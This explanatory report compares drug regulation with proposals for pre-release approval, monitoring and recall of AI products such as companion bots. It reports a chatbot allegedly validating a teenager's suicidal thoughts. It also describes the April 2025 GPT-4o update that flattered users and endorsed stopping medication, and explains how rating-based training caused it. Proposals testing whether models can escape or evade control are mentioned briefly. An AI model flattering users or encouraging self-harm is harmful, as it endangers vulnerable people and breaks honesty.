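# Drug-style safety rules for AI products: testing before release, monitoring, and pauses after serious harm

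## How medicines are tested, monitored and withdrawn

In the United States, the European Union and most other rich countries, a company may not sell a new medicine until a public authority has reviewed evidence about it and approved it. The authority keeps collecting reports of harm while the medicine is on sale, and can restrict or withdraw it. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this. Some lawyers, researchers, officials and bereaved families now argue that companies selling artificial intelligence (AI) should face similar rules. They take much of their vocabulary from drug law, where words such as "safe", "serious" and "recall" do not have their everyday meanings.

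### Two disasters and two laws

In 1937 a Tennessee company began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early drug against bacterial infections, that would appeal to children. The company had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a toxic chemical related to antifreeze, and had not tested the mixture, which American law did not require. *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage*, a medical history of the episode, reports that 105 patients died. A bill to reform drug law had been stalled in Congress for five years, according to *Part II*, a chapter of the FDA's history of itself. The public outcry pushed the bill through, and President Roosevelt signed it on 25 June 1938.

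The *Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (1938) required makers to show that a drug was safe before they sold it. But a maker that filed its evidence could start selling if the FDA raised no objection within a set time.

The second disaster happened mostly abroad. Thousands of women in Western Europe gave birth to malformed babies after taking thalidomide, a sleeping pill sold by the German firm Chemie Grünenthal. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, refused to approve the American application, but about 20,000 American patients had taken the drug by 1962. The Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* describes this use as an unregulated clinical trial.

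In October 1962, Congress passed a law requiring the FDA to approve new drugs before they could go on sale. Makers had to supply substantial evidence that a drug worked, as well as proof that it was safe. In *Promoting Safe and Effective Drugs for 100 Years*, the FDA's Robert Temple explains why a safety disaster led Congress to require proof of effectiveness. Senator Estes Kefauver had already held hearings on drug prices and the poor science behind makers' claims, and thalidomide gave Congress the opening to act on them.

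### From the laboratory to the trials

The maker of a new migraine pill, for example, would first test it in the laboratory and in animals to learn what dose is toxic and what dose people might tolerate. Before giving it to anyone, the maker must send the FDA an investigational new drug application, which contains the animal results, manufacturing information and plans for the human studies. The agency has 30 days to review it. The FDA can impose a clinical hold, which delays or stops the trial, if it sees an unreasonable risk to participants, unqualified investigators, misleading material for volunteers or too little information about the risks. Holds are rare, according to the FDA's *Step 3*, a public guide to clinical research. More often the agency sends comments on how to improve the study.

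Trials in people then run in three phases. The sizes, lengths and success rates below come from the same guide.

| Phase | Participants | Usual length | What researchers want to learn | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 healthy volunteers or patients | Several months | How the drug acts in the body, which doses people tolerate, what the immediate side effects are | About 70% |
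| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | Early signs of benefit, and more about side effects | About 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | Whether the drug benefits a particular group of patients, and which less common side effects it has | 25–30% |

About six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter phase 1 get past phase 3, based on multiplying the three shares. Most of the rest fail before the public can buy them because they do too little good or too much harm.

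In phase 3, some patients take the migraine pill while others take a placebo or an existing treatment. Without the second group, researchers could not tell whether patients improved because of the pill or would have improved anyway. The comparison matters just as much for identifying harm, because some people in any large group will fall ill, go to hospital or die for reasons unrelated to the pill.

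### Safe and effective for a stated use

The maker now files a new drug application. The process from early development to approval can take up to ten years. FDA reviewers must decide whether the drug is safe and effective under the conditions that its label prescribes, recommends or suggests. The label is the official document that states who should take the drug, for what, at what dose and with what warnings. The FDA therefore approves a drug for specific uses. If it approves the pill for preventing migraine in adults, it has not decided whether the pill is safe and effective for back pain or for children. Doctors may still prescribe the pill for those uses, but the maker may not promote it for them.

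Jim Smith, who directed the FDA's new drug policy office, explains in the agency's *Guidance Recap Podcast* that it concludes a drug is safe if "its benefits are expected to outweigh its risks". A drug judged safe can therefore still cause serious harm. Regulators call the comparison of benefits and risks the benefit-risk balance, and there is no formula for it. Reviewers consider how serious the illness is, how well existing treatments work, the evidence of benefits and risks, what remains unknown, and how doctors could manage the risks. Patients with a serious disease and no good treatment will often accept a dangerous drug. Reviewers tolerate much less risk in a product that many healthy people would take for a minor complaint that goes away by itself. So the same rate of liver damage could be unacceptable in a migraine pill but acceptable in a cancer drug.

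The FDA has changed how much proof of effectiveness it wants. The statute calls for "adequate and well-controlled investigations", and the agency generally read the plural as two trials. In 1997 Congress allowed it to accept one such trial plus confirmatory evidence, for example data on the drug's mechanism or on related drugs. In February 2026 the FDA's commissioner and a deputy declared that one study would become the default, according to the Associated Press' *FDA Will Drop Two-Study Requirement for New Drug Approvals* (2026). Both men have since left. The agency's revised draft guidance of June 2026, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products*, does not adopt that default, but it treats one trial with confirmatory evidence as an option whatever disease the drug treats.

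Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, examined all the novel drugs that the FDA approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that, from 2017, approvals were most often based on a single study. Requiring AI companies to run two large trials would therefore hold them to a standard that many recent drugs did not meet.

Approval can come with conditions. The strongest warning the FDA can put on a prescription drug's label is a boxed warning, a short statement of the most serious risks inside a black border at the top. The FDA can go further and restrict distribution, so that only certain doctors or pharmacies may supply the drug, or only patients who meet set requirements may receive it. In 1998 it approved thalidomide under such restrictions for a painful complication of leprosy, requiring pregnancy testing and contraception for women who could conceive. The drug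 was as dangerous to a fetus as it had been in 1961, but its use and the controls around it had changed.

### After the sale begins

Trials miss rare harms because they include too few people. Suppose the migraine pill causes liver failure in one user out of 10,000. If 3,000 people took it during the trials, the chance that at least one suffered liver failure is about 26%. Once a million people take it, about 100 will have liver failure. Post-market surveillance, the collection and analysis of evidence about a product after it goes on sale, is meant to find those cases. It includes further studies, known as phase 4 studies, and individual reports from doctors, patients and makers.

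Drug testing and monitoring both track adverse events. *IND safety reporting*, the rule in the Code of Federal Regulations that governs reports during trials, defines an adverse event as any "untoward medical occurrence" associated with use of a drug, whether or not anyone thinks the drug caused it. The event is serious if it results in death, an immediate risk of death, a new or prolonged hospital stay, persistent or significant incapacity, or a birth defect. Doctors may also count an important medical event that could lead to one of those outcomes without treatment, such as the development of drug dependency. "Serious" therefore describes the outcome and has little to do with how bad the event feels, so a painless irregular heartbeat that puts someone in hospital overnight is serious and a blinding headache that passes in an afternoon is not.

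The threshold for reporting an adverse event is lower after a drug is approved than before. During trials, the maker reports an individual event to the FDA only when some evidence suggests that the drug caused it, within 15 days if the event is serious and unexpected and within 7 if it is also fatal or life-threatening. After approval, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences*, the maker has 15 days to report every event that is both serious and absent from the label, whatever its cause. Events in formal studies are an exception, and there the maker first judges whether the drug may be responsible. Other events go into quarterly reports for three years and yearly reports after that. The rule states that a report is not an admission that the drug caused the harm. This protection makes sense because one report can seldom settle the cause, and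 the FDA wants to see a pattern before anyone has proved that the drug is responsible.

If the pattern turns against the migraine pill, the usual first steps are a new warning on the label or tighter limits on who may take it. Stronger action goes by several names:

- A recall is the removal or correction of a product already on the market. It may cover a single contaminated batch, while the drug keeps its approval.
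- A withdrawal ends a product's sale, or its approval, with no planned return.
- A pause is a temporary stop to a product's availability, for everyone or for one group, until stated conditions are met.

Usage is looser than these definitions. The maker of Tysabri, a multiple sclerosis drug, stopped selling it after cases of a brain infection and later resumed sales under new safeguards. The FDA calls this a voluntary withdrawal, although it amounts to a pause.

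The FDA can withdraw an approval against the maker's wishes, but outside emergencies it must first give notice and offer a hearing. It can also ask the maker to waive the hearing and remove the drug voluntarily. *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, examines the agency as a possible model. It concludes that the FDA's power is greatest before a product reaches the market and drops significantly afterwards. A company has a much stronger incentive to produce the evidence the agency wants while it is waiting for permission to sell than after its product is in wide use.

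### Europe, and the rules for devices

The European Union applies a similar benefit-risk standard through different institutions. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) evaluates many new medicines, including most of the novel ones, and recommends whether to approve them. The European Commission then makes the legal decision, which applies across the Union. National authorities, not the EMA, authorise clinical trials, and they also approve many ordinary medicines for their own countries. The Commission can also suspend a medicine's authorisation until its maker meets set conditions, which is close to a formal pause.

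Medical software falls under the rules for devices, which are usually looser than those for drugs. The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. The simplest, such as bandages, mostly need no review before sale. For the middle risk class, makers usually file a 510(k) notice showing that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, and many do so without a clinical trial. Only the riskiest devices, such as replacement heart valves, normally need full approval based on clinical evidence. Most medical AI, such as software that flags a suspected stroke on a brain scan, has reached American hospitals through the 510(k) route. In Europe, private certification companies designated by governments check the riskier devices, and the EMA does not approve such software.

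This complicates a contrast that supporters of drug-style rules often draw. *Why AI companions need public health regulation, not tech oversight* (2025), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, contrasts the rigorous testing of drugs and medical devices with the minimal oversight of information technology. That comparison is fair for drugs and heart valves but much weaker for the devices that most resemble AI products.

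Whether a program counts as a medical device depends on its intended use, the purpose for which its maker offers it. An app sold to diagnose depression is a device, but a chatbot offered for general conversation ordinarily is not, even if many depressed people confide in it.

### The proposal for AI

A model is a trained AI system, such as the one that writes a chatbot's replies. People use it through an AI product, which combines the model with its maker's instructions, its memory of earlier conversations, an interface and safeguards. Safeguards are measures that stop a model from giving harmful output, such as a separate program that blocks requests for suicide methods. Many products can use the same model with different safeguards. A companion bot is a chatbot that a company designs, or that people use, to simulate friendship, romance or other human company. Character.AI is the best-known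 specialist in companion bots, and Brookings also finds companion features in ChatGPT, Meta AI and Snapchat's My AI.

Under the proposal, the maker of an AI product would have to give a regulator evidence, before release, that the product's benefits outweigh its risks for a stated use and for the people likely to use it. After release, the maker would collect reports of deaths, hospital stays and other serious harm, and pass them on by a deadline. If the risks came to outweigh the benefits, the maker or the regulator would pause, correct or withdraw the product. Supporters differ over how many products such rules should cover. The Brookings commentary concerns companion bots and children. The AI Now Institute judged that the FDA's approach translates best to finished applications, which can be tested for safety and effectiveness in a particular use. It saw potentially intractable problems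 in applying the approach to the underlying models, because testers would have to identify in advance every harm that a general-purpose system might cause.

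## Who wants drug-style rules for AI, and what they ask for

People who call for an "FDA for AI" have different aims. Some want to protect the users of AI products, such as teenagers who talk to companion bots. Others want to stop models from helping someone build a biological weapon or break into a power company's computers, which would mostly harm people who had never used the model. Others want a regulator to check the claims of companies that sell AI for diagnosis or treatment. Each aim needs its own kind of evidence and usually its own regulator, and much of the argument over an FDA for AI comes from people who pursue one aim responding to critics of another.

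### Early proposals, 2017 to 2024

The AI Now Institute traces proposals for such an agency back to 2017. The lawyer Andrew Tutt made one of the earliest, in an article called "An FDA for Algorithms". Tutt compared complex drugs with "black-box" algorithms, whose workings are hard to explain even when their results are clear. He also thought that dangerous algorithms could cause crises like those the FDA had faced, such as the sulfanilamide deaths, and that the government could learn from the agency's history to prevent them.

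The idea reached Congress in 2023, at a Senate hearing on the oversight of AI. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor and a prominent critic of the AI industry, asked for an FDA-like regime that would evaluate large-scale deployments and weigh their risks against their benefits. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, asked for a new agency that would license any project above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence. Under his proposal, models would have to pass specific tests, such as whether they could copy themselves and escape, and independent experts would audit the results. Marcus would decide what to review by how many people a product would reach, while Altman would decide by how powerful the model was. A weak chatbot with a hundred million users would need review under Marcus's proposal but might not under Altman's.

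The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, worked the idea out in more detail in *Safe before sale* (2023). It based its proposal on how the FDA oversees the riskiest medical devices, such as replacement heart valves, rather than drugs. The proposal covers foundation models, which can do many general tasks and which other companies build products on. Developers would notify a regulator before large training runs, document the model and its data, and submit to outside audits. The regulator would then decide whether to approve the model for release. Existing agencies would separately approve its use in risky settings. After release, developers, companies that build on the model and sites that host it would be legally required to restrict, suspend or retire it if harm, misuse or security weaknesses appeared.

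The recommendation sets no threshold for how much harm should trigger that duty. Almost any model with millions of users will harm somebody or be misused, so a literal reading would take nearly all such models off the market. A drug regulator would avoid this by weighing the harm against the benefits.

The institute wanted approval before release mainly to move the burden of proof to developers. Connor Dunlop, who wrote the paper with Merlin Stein, explained this to the journalist Hendrix (2023) in *An FDA for AI?*. Britain's AI Safety Institute had early access to some models, but its staff had to find the dangers themselves. Under FDA-style rules, the developer would have to show the regulator that the model was safe.

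The AI Now Institute's 2024 report favoured reviewing finished applications, whereas the Ada Lovelace Institute wanted approval at the level of the model because a fault there can spread to every product built on it. AI Now accepted that models pose such systemic risks, but suggested that financial regulation might be a better guide to them than drug regulation. At a minimum, it wanted developers to document their models so that reviewers of applications could use that information. It took no position on whether the United States needs a new agency.

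AI Now also pointed out that policymakers have asked AI companies about harm far more often than they have asked for evidence that the products do any good, and weighing benefits against risks requires evidence of both. It added that the buyer of an AI system is often not the person it is used on. A patient who takes a migraine pill hopes to benefit from it, but a job applicant rejected by an employer's software did not choose the software, and the benefit goes to the employer.

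Opponents were already objecting, mainly that requiring approval before AI is sold would lead to technological stagnation and make the United States lose its lead in computing. AI Now quotes Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson making this argument.

### The Raine family's demand

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria, sued OpenAI that August, and Matthew testified before a Senate subcommittee in September. In his testimony, *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (Raine, 2025), he said that Adam first used ChatGPT for homework and that over several months it became his closest confidant. The parents allege that the chatbot validated Adam's suicidal thoughts, drew him away from his family and gave him practical help, though it sometimes displayed crisis resources. By their count, it mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as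 Adam did. Matthew also said that OpenAI's systems flag such messages, but that the company does not alert parents or the authorities, or report the cases to regulators.

According to Raine, OpenAI admitted flaws in its systems on the day the family sued, and later promised improvements over 120 days. He also quoted Altman telling the commentator Tucker Carlson in an interview that the company could perhaps have been more proactive with users who went on to kill themselves. In court, OpenAI has denied that ChatGPT caused Adam's death and blamed misuse of the product.

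Raine asked that OpenAI guarantee to families that ChatGPT is safe or, if it could not, immediately take GPT-4o, the model Adam had used, off the market. He added that, according to press reports, the company had squeezed months of safety testing for GPT-4o into a week.

This demand is stricter than drug law in asking for a guarantee of safety, which no drug maker gives. An FDA reviewer would also have weighed GPT-4o's benefits to other people, and might have kept it available to adults while barring teenagers. The demand is weaker than drug law in leaving the decision to OpenAI rather than a regulator. But its central idea comes from drug law: a company must show that its product is safe enough, and stop selling it until it can.

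The case is also relevant to which products the rules should cover. Adam's parents thought ChatGPT was a study aid. A law limited to products their makers advertise as companions would not have applied to it.

### Bernstein's plan for companion bots

*From Bans to Recalls* (Bernstein, 2026), a Brookings policy brief by the law professor Gaia Bernstein, is the fullest proposal for protecting users. It covers specialist companion bots and the companion features of general products such as ChatGPT. Bernstein divides the harm into three layers.

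The most visible problem is the lack of safeguards. Bots have encouraged users to harm themselves, held sexual conversations with minors and reinforced delusions. Her evidence is mostly lawsuits, chat logs and tests by campaign groups, which show that these things happen but give little indication of how often. She notes one favorable finding, from a study by Bethanie Maples and colleagues in which 3% of participants reported that the companion bot Replika had halted their suicidal thoughts.

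The next problem is design that keeps people talking. Companies give bots human voices, lasting memories and invented life stories, and the bots flatter their users. Some plead with users who try to leave. Bernstein argues that adolescents are especially susceptible, because the brain regions that respond to social reward develop before those that control impulses. A bot could have excellent safeguards against talk of suicide and still harm users through these design features.

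The deepest harm is the loss of human relationships and the skills they require. Children learn from disagreement and embarrassment, which an always agreeable bot removes, and adults may lose skills they already have. The evidence is thinnest for this harm. Bernstein reports that Americans aged 15 to 24 spent about 150 minutes a day with friends in person in 2003 and 35 minutes in 2024. But ChatGPT appeared only in late 2022, so companion bots cannot explain most of the decline. She also cites research that found some advantages in moderate chatbot use and more loneliness with heavy, long-term use.

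She sorts existing and proposed laws by the layers they address. Most address safeguards, for example by requiring a bot to offer crisis resources when a user mentions suicide. Some address engagement by requiring reminders that the bot is not human or that it is time for a break. Laws that keep minors away from companion bots altogether address all three layers, and she considers them the most complete. She thinks a broad legal duty of loyalty to users could also address all three and protect adults too, though it might work more slowly.

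Bernstein's long-term plan starts with pre-market approval. Before launch, a company would have to show that its bot operates within safeguards, does not foster excessive use and does not displace human relationships. The rules would apply because of a bot's effects on health, whatever its maker intended. Unlike a drug maker, the company would not have to show that its product benefits users. That might suit a product people use for entertainment, but it leaves a regulator with no clear way to decide how much risk is worth accepting.

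Bernstein treats recall as the most urgent tool because approval would not affect bots already in use. A regulator would receive mandatory reports of adverse effects and of changes in use, such as the hours people spend with a bot. If a bot proved unsafe, the regulator could order the company to change or remove it. Bernstein expects such orders to be rare. Most recalls of cars and medical devices are formally voluntary, and companies cooperate because they know the regulator could compel them. Car makers already carry out some recalls through over-the-air software updates, and a chatbot company could disable a harmful feature in the same way.

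A recalled bot could return once its maker had made it safe. Bernstein compares this with drug approval, where more than a third of applications first receive a letter listing deficiencies and most companies that resubmit eventually win approval. She thinks a common rule would also help companies that now fear losing users to less careful rivals. She leaves open whether the FDA, the Federal Trade Commission (which polices unfair business practices) or a new body would have the power to order recalls. She also leaves open how many cases, or what rate of harm, would justify an order.

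### Is an age restriction a recall?

Bernstein argues that Congress does not need to wait for this whole system, because bills that people call bans are already recalls. Her main example is the GUARD Act, a 2025 Senate bill that would keep minors from using bots that simulate human relationships. It would not cover customer-service bots or travel planners. In her account, the bill would remove unsafe products from the market for minors until companies redesign them. She also has a political reason for changing the name, writing that "ban" brings to mind a nanny state, while recalls belong to an established tradition of product safety.

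The comparison holds in part. A recall can correct a product without removing it, and a pause can apply to a single group. But a recall normally begins with a fault in a particular product, while the GUARD Act would rule on a whole category of products in advance. A company with good evidence that its own companion bot was safe for 15-year-olds would have no regulator to show it to, at least as Bernstein describes the bill.

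The route back to the market also differs. After a recall, a company can resume sales once it repairs the fault, but under the GUARD Act it could offer a bot to minors again only if the bot stopped simulating companionship, which would make it a different product. A New York bill that Bernstein also cites is closer to a recall, because a company could remove the features the bill lists as unsafe for minors, such as emotional appeals and memory of personal details, and keep the rest.

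Bernstein excludes laws that admit minors with a parent's consent because some minors would keep their access. Such arrangements are ordinary in drug law. A prescription lets some people have a product after a responsible adult has agreed, and people don't generally call the prescription system a ban or a failed recall.

An age limit is better described as a condition of sale, like the restrictions under which the FDA approved thalidomide in 1998. A recall requires the company to fix the bot, while an age limit mainly requires it to check ages, and a user who turns 18 gets the same bot unchanged. The GUARD Act would become a pause for minors if Congress added a safety standard that a bot could meet and a body to judge the evidence. Bernstein's longer-term plan would supply both.

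Age limits do not make companies produce proof about each product, which is what Bernstein most wants from a recall. But they can be quick to apply, and legislators can justify them without waiting for that proof.

### The White House and the FDA comparison

The Trump administration briefly adopted the comparison with drugs in the spring of 2026, for reasons unrelated to companion bots. The AI company Anthropic had developed a model, Claude Mythos, that was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. On 6 May Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House's National Economic Council, told Fox Business that officials were studying an executive order on how to evaluate such models before release. He said the public would get them once they were "proven safe — just like an FDA drug", according to Goldman (2026), *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden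 did*. Until then the administration had attacked its predecessor's AI safety rules as burdensome.

The White House invited technology executives to a signing ceremony on 21 May. President Trump postponed it hours beforehand, objecting to parts of the order and warning that more oversight could weaken the United States against China, according to Mondaq's *May 2026 Health Policy Update* (2026). Görgen's *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (2026) cites Washington Post reporting that Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the president's former AI adviser David Sacks had each spoken to Trump shortly before.

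The leaked draft, which Görgen describes, contained no plan for drug-style approval, although that title suggests that Trump gave one up. Hassett's comparison never matched the draft either. Companies would have chosen whether to take part, the government would have had access to the most capable models for 90 days before launch, and a clause ruled out mandatory licensing.

On 2 June Trump signed a revised order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It requires agencies to design a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs electronic espionage, decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their hacking ability. A clause in the relevant section provides that nothing in the section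 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause limits what officials can do under that section, but Congress could still create a licensing system by law.

Sacks called the cut from 90 days to 30 a game changer because companies could now comply without delaying their releases, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*. The White House science office said in a statement that overseeing all new models would chill free speech and innovation. The conservative site NewsBusters reproduced the statement in *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026).

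The order therefore lacks almost all the defining features of drug approval. Companies do not have to submit evidence, nobody decides whether a model's benefits outweigh its risks, and no provision allows a model to be removed after release. Görgen adds that the FDA is a civilian agency that takes public comment on its rules, publishes its evaluations and must defend its decisions in court, while the NSA works in secret.

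In July the departing White House adviser Sriram Krishnan again ruled out formal licensing, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026). But by then the government had forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, and OpenAI had delayed a release after a reported request from the White House. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) argued that the order might have created an FDA for AI in practice, and a bad one, because nobody outside the process knew what made a model too dangerous to release or what would make it safe enough. Cato opposes approval rules, but its complaint is fair, because a drug company at least knows what it has to prove.

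### Approval or a power to block

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work that led to modern AI, still wants full drug-style approval for AI products. In October 2026 he said AI companies should have to convince a federal regulator that their products are safe before releasing them, as drug companies do with "about $1 billion worth of work". He called this the very least AI should have, according to Entrepreneur's *He Helped Create Modern AI*.

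Most proposals in Washington ask for less than drug-style approval, which keeps a product off the market until the regulator approves it. Some would instead create a blocking power, under which a product can go on sale unless somebody with authority stops it. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working on such a power in September, together with a duty of care for AI companies.

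Anthropic has offered lawmakers its own draft bill, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which is based on reporting by Politico. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's control. Independent evaluators, whom the developer could pay, would have 72 hours to report such a risk to the Commerce Department, which could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft reasonable but weaker than a rival House bill, the FRONTIER Act.

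Neither Adam Raine's death nor a hundred similar deaths would come near that threshold, because the draft does not list psychological harm among the causes it covers. That omission makes sense in a bill about catastrophes, but it means Congress could pass an "AI safety" law that includes a power to halt models and does nothing about companion bots. Both Anthropic's draft and the Senate negotiators' text would also override some state laws. Depending on the wording, that could remove state rules on companion bots without replacing them.

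Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further on 30 November. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, he proposed mandatory risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally, and a government power to block models that fail independent tests. Assessment would begin earlier than in drug law because a dangerous model could escape or do damage inside the laboratory. The FDA first reviews a drug after the company has made it but before human volunteers take it. *AI Threat Prevention Act*, published on 4 December by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, summarises a bill that would require independent testing before the use or deployment of systems that could enable cyberattacks, help build weapons or evade human control, and would ban the most dangerous ones outright. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg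 Casar want a permanent ban, which no safety evidence could lift, on AI too powerful for people to control.

The table compares the proposals that specify the most.

| Proposal | Products covered | What the maker must show before release | What would trigger removal | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, 2023 | Models above a set level of capability | Passes in tests for dangerous abilities, plus independent audits | Breach of safety standards | A new licensing agency |
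| Ada Lovelace Institute, 2023 | General-purpose models, and risky uses of them | Evidence of safety, with outside audits | Harmful impacts, misuse or security weaknesses | A regulator for models, and existing agencies for particular uses |
| Raine, 2025 | ChatGPT and GPT-4o | A guarantee of safety, for a product already on sale | No guarantee | OpenAI |
| Bernstein, 2026 | Companion bots, including companion features of general chatbots | Working safeguards, no excessive use, no displacement of human relationships | Failure on any of these, with no stated threshold | The FDA, the Federal Trade Commission or a new body |
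| White House order, June 2026 | Models with advanced hacking ability | Nothing (voluntary access for up to 30 days) | None stated | The NSA's director decides which models qualify |
| Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 | The most powerful models | Results of its own tests and an independent evaluation | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from listed causes | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |

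### Medical claims

None of these proposals is mainly about AI that companies sell as medicine. The Ada Lovelace Institute left out medical AI, and Bernstein left out chatbots used for therapy. Medical device law already covers a chatbot that a company offers as a treatment for depression, and the FDA can ask whether it works.

Drug-style testing fits medical claims better than the other two aims, because the maker has named a use and a group of patients, and researchers can measure whether those patients improve. A trial of a depression chatbot in adults would not show whether the same bot is a good friend for a lonely 13-year-old, or whether the underlying model can hack into a bank. Hassett's comparison with an FDA drug left out a difference in who is at risk. A migraine trial enrolls the kind of people the pill might hurt. With Mythos, the people at risk were the owners of computers that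 somebody else might attack, so a trial among the model's users would have missed them.

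## What counts as the product when software keeps changing

An approval has to specify the product it covers, which is easy for a medicine. The FDA approves a particular substance, in a set form and dose, for a stated use, and the maker must keep producing it by the process the agency reviewed. A migraine pill sold five years after approval contains what the pills in the trials contained, so the trial results still apply to it. The maker of a chatbot, by contrast, can retrain the model, rewrite its instructions or replace a safeguard at any time, and users may notice only a change of tone. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell list the difficulty of defining the product among several doubts about drug-style approval for the most advanced models.

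### Model, product, version or use

Suppose a company supplies the same model to two others. One builds a homework helper and the other builds a companion bot. Lonely teenagers come to harm using the companion bot, while the homework helper only makes some algebra mistakes. A regulator that approves or refuses models has no good option here, because refusing this one would remove a useful tutor and approving it would clear a companion that nobody has tested. Much of what makes the companion bot dangerous, such as its invented character and its memory of personal details, was added by the company that built the product and is not in the model.

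Approving models makes more sense for dangers that follow a model into every product, such as skill at breaking into computers. For medical devices, the FDA has suggested an approach closer to how it handles drug ingredients. An ingredient supplier can file confidential details with the agency, and drug makers then refer to that file in their own applications. The FDA never approves the ingredient by itself. A similar file for AI models would not authorise a model for any medical use, according to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), and each device maker would still have to show that its own product was safe and effective. But an AI supplier can update the model inside a device after its release, as National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices* points out, whereas an ingredient supplier cannot alter pills that have already been sold.

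Approving finished products, which the AI Now Institute prefers, solves the problem of the two companies because each product gets its own decision, but it does not solve the problem of ChatGPT. Adam Raine used ChatGPT as both a homework helper and a confidant, and no setting separated the two uses. A conversation about an essay can turn into one about loneliness within a few lines. A British commission on medical AI has proposed regulating by function, which techUK's *Safe, Fast and Trusted* describes as focusing oversight on the specific medical functions of a product that does many things. That could work for an AI scribe, which listens to a consultation and writes the doctor's notes, because its maker can add or remove a feature that suggests diagnoses. Companionship in a general chatbot is not a separate feature that the maker can remove.

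A version is the closest software equivalent to a drug's fixed substance, but versions don't last long. OpenAI says it made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year in ChatGPT. The FDA aims to review a standard new drug in about ten months, so at that pace most versions would have been replaced before the agency reached a decision. The same version can also behave differently for different users. ChatGPT can remember earlier conversations, so someone who has confided in it for months may get different answers from someone who opened an account yesterday.

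The remaining option is to approve an AI product for a particular use, as drug law does. But users can choose a different one. A patient normally needs a doctor's agreement to use a prescription drug off-label, while a 13-year-old can turn a homework helper into a best friend without anyone's permission. The maker could enforce the stated use by training the helper to steer conversations back to schoolwork, and a regulator could test whether it does. The maker of a general chatbot would have to either list companionship as a use and provide evidence for it, or block it. Use seems the most workable basis for approval, as long as makers have to enforce the stated use and not just write it in the terms of service. Regulators would still need a rule about versions, because an update can make a bot more dangerous without changing its use.

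### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

For example, on 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users absurdly. OpenAI later acknowledged that the update also validated users' doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In one widely shared exchange, it congratulated a user who claimed to have stopped taking medication. Researchers call this tendency to tell people what they want to hear sycophancy.

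OpenAI publicly explained what had gone wrong on 2 May. After a model has learned from a vast amount of text, its developers refine it by scoring its answers and training it towards those that score well. The April update added scores based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. It also included changes meant to improve the use of memory and bring in fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main scoring signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

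Before OpenAI released the update, its automated tests of the model's behaviour generally gave good results, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. But some expert testers reported that its behaviour felt slightly off. None of the tests that decided the release measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. OpenAI released the update because users had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. The user trial was a poor check for sycophancy because it measured whether people liked the answers, and the update had trained the model to give answers that people like.

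After complaints from users, the company changed the model's instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. The restored GPT-4o was probably close to the one Adam Raine had been using when he died two weeks before the update. Reversing an update only helps if the older version was safe, and Raine's parents say it was not.

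Whether an approval system would have stopped the update depends on how it defined a change. ChatGPT's use, name and interface stayed the same. OpenAI expected the effects to be subtle and did not announce the update in advance, so a rule requiring approval only for changes that makers considered major would probably have missed it. A rule that covered every retraining would have caught it, along with a great many harmless updates. If the rule had also covered changes to instructions, it could have delayed Sunday night's repair.

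Comparing the behaviour of the old and new versions would work better. The maker would run the same tests on both, including conversations with simulated users who describe delusions or plan to stop a treatment, and would need approval if the answers differed by more than a set amount. Somebody still has to think of the right tests. OpenAI had not included one for sycophancy, but a regulator might have, since researchers had been publishing measurements of it for about two years.

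### How drug and device law handle change

Medicines change after approval, in their packaging, manufacture and sometimes use. European law calls these changes variations and grades them by how much they could affect quality, safety or effectiveness. The last column of the table shows how a regulator might grade changes to a chatbot in the same way.

| Grade | Example for a medicine | What the maker must do | Possible equivalent for a chatbot |
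|---|---|---|---|
| Type IA | The company changes its address | Make the change, then notify the regulator within a year | Correcting a spelling mistake in the interface |
| Type IB | A longer shelf life, with data to support it | Notify the regulator and wait 30 days for an objection | Rewording the instructions on how the bot answers users in distress |
| Type II | Use against another disease | Wait for approval, often for 60 days or more | Training on a new kind of score, or offering a homework helper as a companion |
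| Extension | An injection in place of a tablet | Go through an assessment like that of a new medicine | Replacing the model |

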